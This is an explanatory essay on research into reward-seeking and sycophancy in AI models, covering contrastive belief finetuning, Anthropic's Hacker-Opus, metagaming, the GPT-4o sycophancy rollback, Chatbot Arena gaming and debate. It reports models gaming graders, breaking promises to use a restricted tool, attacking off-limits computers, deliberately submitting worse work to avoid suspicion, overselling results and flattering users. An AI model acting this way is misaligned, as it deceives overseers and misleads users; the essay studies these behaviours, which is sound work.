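In July 2026, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a method that avoids both problems. They changed a model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training it further on invented articles, memos and textbook pages that all take some claim for granted. The *contrastive* version uses two copies of the model and gives them opposite beliefs. It works like this:

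1. The researchers pick a harmless choice with two options. Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, for example, and the program runs the same either way. The other choices they used were between two ways of building a list (a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension) and between two ways of handling errors.
2. They pick a rival to the grader. This is either the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that models should care little about, an invented EU law.
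3. They describe a world in which the grader rewards double quotes and the rival prefers single ones. A language model expands the description into about 4,600 documents for each side.
4. They finetune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

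The documents describe what each side wants and never how AI models respond, because a model might otherwise copy the behaviour it read about.

The tests include a rival preference because simpler trials failed. When the researchers instilled only one preference at a time, models attributed it to whomever they aimed to please. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. A model that aims to please users might likewise learn that the grader rewards double quotes and infer that users like them too. The documents prevent this inference by also stating that users prefer single quotes.

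The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f)

Here f is one of the two options, and R is the share of programs that use it. The table shows this calculation for three imaginary models, with users as the rival and double quotes as f.

| Model | Double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't | Double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
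|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Mostly follows users | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Likes double quotes and ignores everyone | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes any general tendency to use double quotes. But a gap of zero is hard to interpret, because the model might ignore both sides, give them equal weight, or fail to recall the documents while programming. The researchers found that models could often answer direct questions about an instilled belief but then not use it on a task.

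Percentage points also make changes near 0% or 100% look small, so the researchers mostly reported the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with log(R / (1 − R)). Rises from 50% to 58% and from 90% to 98% are both 8 points. In log-odds, the first is a rise of 0.32, because the odds go from 1 to about 1.4, and the second is a rise of 1.69, because the odds go from 9 to 49.

### Models with known loyalties

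Højmark and colleagues could not check whether their measurement of o3 was correct, because nobody knew in advance whom o3 was trying to please. They therefore also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. They started with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and trained three versions, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they gave the model workplace documents in which the three parties disagreed, told it to act for one of them, and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as though it wanted to please that party for its own sake, and trained it on the result.

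On short Python tasks, the method always identified the party that each version was trained to please. When the documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences about comprehensions, the version trained to please graders favoured the grader by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to the training rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had instilled loyalty to users less firmly than the other two loyalties. This version still favoured the grader less than the original model did.

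That explanation is plausible, but anyone who didn't know how the model was trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of a single gap.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had rewarded two models for passing automated tests on coding tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. The table shows the two models' grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

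| Model | Average gap, original | Average gap, after learning to cheat | Gap against users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 | 29 → 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 | 0 → 7 |

The documents didn't mention cheating. A model that had only learned a few tricks for beating tests wouldn't be expected to adopt the grader's preferences about lists, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader. Before seeing these results, Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed its training more deeply than Kimi had. Kimi's results are harder to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi comes from a different company.

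### The gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from a training run meant to make o3 more capable. OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints any safety training, so they are not the o3 that the public used. Each checkpoint required 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest whenever the grader was one of the pair. It changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The gap rose steeply on short Python tasks, but the rise was smaller and sometimes uncertain on two other sets, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

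The pairs without a grader are meant to rule out the possibility that later checkpoints obey whatever they have read. They are less effective at ruling out better recall of the documents. Suppose a model gives equal weight to what users and the leadership want, and slightly more to what the grader wants. As its recall of all the documents improves, its grader gap will grow while its gap between users and leadership stays at zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* considers several such explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and concludes that none accounts for the rise, but the evidence comes from a single training run.

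### Honesty that depends on the grader

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In their main task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but to get the necessary access it has to promise a supervisor that it won't use the tool. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse.

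| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finished tasks therefore made little difference, perhaps because the model already assumed this. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour a great deal, and the copy that learned this kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who tested only that copy could easily miss that its behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader.

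A second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, gave the same pattern. But each rate comes from one finetuned copy, and another copy might have behaved a little differently. When the researchers finetuned a smaller model five times on overlapping sets of documents, its rates varied by 4 to 6 points. Variation of that size makes a difference of 16 points much less certain than one of 78.

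### What readers doubted

Some readers questioned whether the documents were believable. A company's leadership is unlikely to have a strict policy on quotation marks, whereas an automated grader might well reward a consistent style, so models may have given the grader's preference more weight for that reason alone. The researchers accept that such differences could bias the size of a gap, but argue that they can't explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint read the same documents. That argument would fail if later checkpoints were better at spotting the less likely story, but a search of the models' written reasoning found no clear case of a model doubting the documents. More capable models might notice that a story is unlikely, and the method would then stop working.

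Another suggestion was that models cite the grader to justify something they were already inclined to do. For example, a model inclined to break a promise to finish its task could reason that the grader would approve. This could explain part of the honesty result, because a model that believes the grader rewards honesty can't use that justification. It explains the coding style results poorly, because using double quotes needs no justification.

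Another dispute is whether reward-seeking explains the faults people encounter when using these models. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes left by training. Its author complains that Anthropic's Claude Opus makes its work look more successful than it is. The model readily agrees that he dislikes this but keeps doing it. If it were trying to satisfy him, or even a gullible judge of whether he was satisfied, it should have stopped.

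A researcher who had worked on the contrastive tests objected in the comments that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The essay's author replied that he already accepted this, and that his point was about which behaviours appear in which situations. One would expect blind selection to produce the kind of reflex he describes. The contrastive method could help to identify such a reflex, because a pure reflex would be equally common in both copies. So far the researchers have mostly used the method on short programming tasks, which are very different from the conversations he was complaining about.

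### Anthropic's trained reward seeker

In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment to test how being rewarded for cheating changes a model. Its researchers took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's own training environments, all of which they knew a model could cheat in. They considered this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

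Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in situations unlike its training. In simulated security exercises, it attacked off-limits computers to get an answer key, including some it had described as belonging to real outside organisations. The original snapshot never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward, and it would give dangerous advice if a grader seemed to want it. Its written reasoning placed great weight on scoring well.

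In tests with no clear grader, or where misconduct would not have raised its score, Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved. The researchers found no sign that it tried to protect itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task. One of them said that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed a problem.

Hacker-Opus behaved worse when something was grading it, because it had learned from graders that rewarded cheating. Baseball umpires, by contrast, showed less favouritism in ballparks where the league used cameras to check their calls and penalise bad ones.

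The pattern fits reward-seeking well, but the evidence is less tightly controlled than in the contrastive tests. Situations with and without a visible grader differ in other ways, and in some situations the model had nothing to gain by misbehaving. Comparing Hacker-Opus with its starting point also doesn't by itself separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of so much extra reinforcement learning. Anthropic concluded only that cheating during training is a plausible contributor to the recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems.

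### Metagaming

In March 2026, OpenAI adopted the word "metagaming" for models' "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". The word comes from tabletop role-playing games, where a player is metagaming if she acts on information her character couldn't have, such as by avoiding a door because the organiser smiled when she mentioned it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an o3 checkpoint was instructed not to use code for a calculation. It considered using code anyway, but followed the instruction after concluding that the code run would be seen.

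Metagaming and reward-seeking can occur separately. A model can infer what a grader wants and then do something else. It can also pursue a reward described in the task without reasoning about anything outside the task's scenario.

OpenAI found that metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training. One form of it is remarking that a task looks like an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs on such tests that included this remark rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there. The model's behaviour didn't always change as metagaming increased. In a test where it could hide its survey answers from a safety board, it reasoned more and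 more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start.

Safety training reduced metagaming only from 62.1% of runs to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the final model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader might help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that is honest for its own reasons should stay honest when it thinks the grader rewards something else.

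The tirade's author also attacked the concept of metagaming. He argued that a language model receives text, and any capable model will take into account who wrote it and why, so it is unclear where the "narrative" ends. One of the researchers behind the term agreed that it was loose, but pointed to cases where a model's reasoning raises concerns about monitors and rewards that are not in its task. Borderline cases make the percentages uncertain, because somebody has to decide what counts. The grader gap avoids this problem because it depends on what the model does, so nobody has to classify its reasoning.

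Models other than o3 also metagame. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by an AI safety institute, notes that several sources have found metagaming in models' written reasoning. It seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled staff conversations with Codex, its coding assistant, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures leave out any metagaming that the models didn't write down.

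### Looking for the grader inside the model

Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for thoughts they don't write down. It uses the term *grader awareness* for signs that a model represents the fact that something will score its work. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. The card reports that a monitor of internal activity detected grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

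Awareness of a grader needn't affect behaviour, just as a student can know that an essay will be marked without writing for the marker. Anthropic tested whether it did in a later model, Claude Fable 5, by suppressing the internal pattern associated with graders. The model then earned less reward in training environments that were easy to exploit, so the pattern did have an effect. But the changes were mostly superficial, with the model dropping habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged. The awareness usually seemed to be a passive belief that the work would be graded, though in some cases the model did appear to be acting to please the grader.

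This experiment weakens the model's thought of a grader, whereas contrastive finetuning changes what the model thinks the grader wants. A model that always writes long comments because a grader might like them should write shorter ones if researchers suppress that thought. It should also write shorter ones if contrastive finetuning leads it to believe that the grader prefers short comments.

### From automated graders to human judges

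Nearly all the graders in these tests were programs or other AI models. In the contrastive study, people appear mainly as users and company leaders whose wishes conflict with what the grader rewards. The results show that some models will put an automated grader ahead of people, but they don't show whether those models would treat a human rater's approval the same way.

A model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward could plausibly do the same when a person decides the reward, since it has no obvious reason to stop. Models can also anticipate suspicion. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The checker it had in mind was not necessarily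 human.

The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer beyond programming. The researchers chose programming partly because it gives clear clues about what earns reward, such as whether the tests pass, and they expected reward-seeking to be strongest there. The honesty result also appeared in the test with falsified reports, so they suggest that the trend may extend to other kinds of task. They caution, however, that their measurements describe only the tasks they tested. Human raters are less consistent than a set of tests. One commenter on the tirade suggested that when a grader is complicated, a model can't easily guess what it rewards, and the surest way to score well may be to do what the user would like.

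That would offer some protection with human judges, but only where their tastes are hard to predict. Reviewers of conference papers gave higher marks to padded reviews, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. A model can exploit a weakness that most raters share even with little information about an individual rater.

The contrastive method could test this. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents implying that human raters reward long answers while users want short ones, and give another copy documents implying the reverse. They could then replace the human raters in the documents with an automated grader and see whether the gap between the two copies' behaviour changed. They could also test cases where the raters disagree with the reward model that stands in for them during RLHF. If a model followed the reward model in those cases, it would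 be pursuing the score, even if it had seemed eager to please people.

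## Commercial AI systems shaped by human approval

Few people outside an AI company can finetune its models on opposite beliefs or inspect how it trained them. Outsiders can see how the released models answer, how users react, and what the company discloses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. The company disclosed an unusual amount about the update.

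### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

The update changed GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT users had been talking to since the previous May. At the time of the update, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

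In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the withdrawn model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that the model had fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The second account describes the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also used fresher training data and changed the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

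An invented example shows how this could happen without any signal becoming less accurate. A user asks whether to quit her job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery.

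Before OpenAI released the update, the model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was testing the model on much the same judgments it had just trained it to win. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery will count as an improvement in both training and testing.

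OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model and know the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Some of them were concerned about the updated model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test that measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had reacted well, though nobody had asked those users to judge it against the Model Spec. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

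OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have" contributed and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The update bundled several changes, and OpenAI did not compare it in either account with a version trained without the thumbs signal. In the first account, OpenAI also described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the important change may have been how much weight it gave that feedback.

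### How often models take the user's side

Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic GPT-4o had become. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It studied *social sycophancy*, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, whereas most earlier research had looked at whether models agree with false statements. A model can affirm a user while contradicting what she said, as when she writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you".

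They used another language model to pick out the answers that explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and those that explicitly declined to. The *action endorsement rate* is the affirming answers' share of these two groups. They calculated it for three sets of prompts:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' average rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%.
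- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The forum's readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, so the human rate was 0%.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The study's headline finding is that AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That number appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. On general advice, the models' rate of 87% is more than twice the 39% for people, so the relative gap is much larger than 49%. The 47 is a gap between models and people only if people would have endorsed none of the harmful actions.

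The rates also exclude most answers to two of the sets, because a typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model with a 47% endorsement rate for harmful actions would therefore have explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all those it was shown. In some of the remaining answers, the model may have approved implicitly, for example by helping with the plan without commenting on it.

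The human answers used for comparison came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to a preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Such people may be blunter than a friend, and columnists are paid partly to be interesting. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's method in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users regard a chatbot as a neutral outsider. Judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. It is still unknown whether friends and relatives would side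 with the user more often.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States on how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI system.

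In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be critical. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were with the flattering version than with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

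| Rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

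Flattery reduced people's willingness to make amends by 28% and 21% in the imagined dilemmas and by 10% in the live chats. The 10% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because participants in the chats knew much more about the conflict than the chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues also found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute after receiving critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice.

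Participants trusted advice less if they thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A warm tone made no significant difference to this influence either, so it seems to have come from the affirmation. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

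The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. The study also did not check whether participants later apologised to anyone in the live-chat conflicts.

The ratings of quality matter most for training. A participant who says she would use the chatbot again is the authority on what she wants. But if she rates bad advice highly because the chatbot took her side, her rating is an error that a developer could train into the next model. Each participant used only one version, so nobody chose flattery over criticism after seeing both. RLHF usually relies on direct comparisons, and people might judge differently if they also saw the critical answer. Thumbs-up ratings are closer to the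 experiment, since the user sees and rates only one answer.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Some developers compete openly for people's approval on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes supplied the data for one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same Bradley–Terry model that developers use to fit reward models. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties. Journalists and AI companies follow the ranking closely, so a high place is valuable to a developer.

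Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An "experimental" version of one of them, Maverick, reached second place on LMArena behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. LMArena's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, which credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version".

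The operator published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. AINews reported that when the operator tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for "conversationality".

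If voters enjoyed the chatty answers more, their votes correctly recorded that. But people who took the score as a measure of the model they could download were misled, because it belonged to a different model. Those who took it as a measure of accuracy or reasoning were relying on votes that may have rewarded charm instead. Releasing the experimental version would have given people the model that earned the score, but it wouldn't have made the score a better measure of accuracy or reasoning.

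### Twenty-seven private entries

Meta had tried other versions too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. It identified 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said that their own experience of entering models had prompted the study.

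The highest score among many entries tends to overstate that entry's quality, for the same reason that the winner of the essay contest was overrated. Suppose a company enters 27 identical models, and chance spreads their scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so the company could expect to publish a score about 20 points too high.

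Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The operator, now called Arena, objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was only noise. That is true, but the complaint was that a company can benefit from noise if it is allowed to discard its unlucky scores.

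The two sides also disagreed about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues summarised their simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, which would raise its share of votes from 50% to less than 52%. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues had found no private entries from academic laboratories and suspected that many developers didn't know private testing was allowed.

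Arena's best argument is that voting continues after a model's release. If luck adds 20 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes should reduce the excess to about 10 points, and 27,000 more should reduce it to about 2. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

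New votes remove the effect of luck from a score, but not the effect of a taste that voters share. If a company tests 27 variants that really differ and the winner uses the most emoji, new voters who also like emoji will keep its score high. Arena regards this as the site working properly, since a real gain has to come from a model that people prefer. Whether it is an improvement depends on what the company and its customers want the score to measure. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they couldn't tell how Meta chose among them or how much it gained.

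A company can also learn voters' habits from the prompts and votes that the site passes on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data, its win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Performance on other tasks hardly improved. But they measured the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, and Arena objected that this is weak evidence about human votes. The win rate could also have risen because the model got better at answering the kinds of question people ask on the site, which would be useful to them.

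### Subtracting length and emoji

The operator had already tried to separate style from content. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published a ranking that adjusted for an answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The method adds style to the formula that predicts votes. If P is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's, then

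log(P / (1 − P)) = (score of A − score of B) + β × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)

where β measures how much voters reward that feature of style across all contests. With several features, each has its own β. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, and its longer answers alone would be enough to win 57%. The formula attributes most of its lead to length and predicts that it would win about 53% if the answers were equally long.

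After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two smaller models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Arena later extended the correction to emoji and the emotional tone of answers. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 then dropped, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, moved up.

These adjustments have two weaknesses. First, a model's answers may be longer because they cover more of the question, in which case subtracting the effect of length also subtracts some real merit. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem by padding reviews themselves, so they knew the extra words contained nothing new. Arena instead uses whatever the models happened to write, and calls its own analysis observational. Second, the adjustments cover only the features somebody thought to count. A developer who can no longer gain from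 emoji might gain from confident wording or invented detail instead, which a count of headings would not detect.

### Other explanations for flattery

OpenAI's account, the Stanford experiments and the Arena votes all fit the idea that training on approval makes models flatter people. Cheng and colleagues wrote that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models toward appeasement. In a letter, Meng went further, calling sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences and crediting the experiments with establishing a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave. The experiments randomised which advice people read, so they are good evidence that flattering advice changes people's intentions. They didn't vary the models' training, so they can't show why commercial models flatter people.

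There are other possible causes. Language models learn from text in which people often reassure each other. Developers may also ask for warmth on purpose. OpenAI listed being supportive among the qualities it wanted in ChatGPT, and noted that such qualities can have unintended side effects. A chatbot is also given only the user's side of a quarrel, and if it treats that account as true, it will tend to agree with the user. This one-sidedness can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit's readers saw the same posts and still blamed the writers.

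A developer could separate these causes by training the same starting model twice, once with user feedback and once without, and giving both versions Cheng and colleagues' prompts. Williams and colleagues' laboratory study with simulated users showed that training on feedback can produce manipulative chatbots, but it did not measure how much of the flattery in any commercial product comes from that training. The GPT-4o episode comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, but OpenAI changed several things at once.

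It is even harder to tell whether any of these models represented the people judging them. GPT-4o could have become sycophantic through blind selection alone. The people at Meta who tuned Maverick for human preference were modelling the voters, but Maverick itself needn't have been. Approval would have risen in the same way if the two companies' models had been predicting users' reactions in detail. Contrastive finetuning could help distinguish these cases, but outsiders don't have the access it requires.

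If a chatbot flattered a user only after its memory recorded that she disliked criticism, it would at least be using information about its judge. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The same uncertainty applies when models oversell their work, as one user complained that Claude Opus does. A model that oversold only work that is hard to check might be exploiting its judge. It might also be unable to assess its own work accurately, and so make more false claims when there is no failed test or error message to correct it. A better test would keep the task and the model's information the same and change only whether the model expects someone to check the result.

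## Trials of ways to make judgement harder to exploit

OpenAI's researchers had noticed that their simulated robot was faking a grasp, so they could add depth cues to stop it. Other remedies are meant to work even against tricks that nobody has noticed. Some give the judge more information or ask for her verdict later. Others correct the reward model, or change what a model learns when an exploit succeeds.

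Changing the judge or the reward model also gives the optimiser something new to exploit, because training will favour whatever the new version accepts. To find out whether the new version is harder to exploit, researchers have to train a model to score well with it while checking the model's work against gold labels. Few trials have done this, and very few have involved human judges.

### Debate before a human judge

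In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognise it when an opponent points it out, so debate should work if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Some of the early successes came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text but the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debate helped weaker judges answer questions about a story under these conditions, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the debaters' quotations also gave the judges evidence they couldn't have found themselves. Debate has had a smaller advantage when the judge can read the passage too, so some of the benefit probably came from that evidence.

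Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. They recruited 507 people online to choose between pairs of claims about ten little-known topics in science and technology. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. Some participants chose the claim they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single AI consultant that defended one of the claims, true or not.

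Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The gain from debate looks larger than it should because participants started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. When the final question was about a claim related to the one debated, participants got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Debate seems to have helped, but participants were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

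Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues gave confident judges more weight in a group vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, though a vote can't correct a mistake that most judges share. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports better results, with human judges reaching 70.1% accuracy. It also tested language models as judges, each playing a person with a particular background. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom the judge was playing and 77.3% when they didn't. This knowledge therefore gave the dishonest debater no obvious advantage, though a debater trained to use it might gain one.

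Debate's main weakness is that the better persuader may win. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people weren't confident of the answer, language models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as truths. Judges most need a debate when they are unsure in this way. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Truth also had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a language model than when it was a person, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. But each conversation was with a single model, and an opponent might have exposed some of the false arguments.

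Carro and colleagues neither trained their debaters to win nor told them what the judges believed, so their results provide little evidence about what would happen if debaters learned these judges' habits.

### Debaters trained to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train the debaters, but used an AI model as the judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model gives the verdicts instead of people.) The same model learned to solve maths problems as the generator and to argue that the solutions were wrong as the critic. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the generator, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

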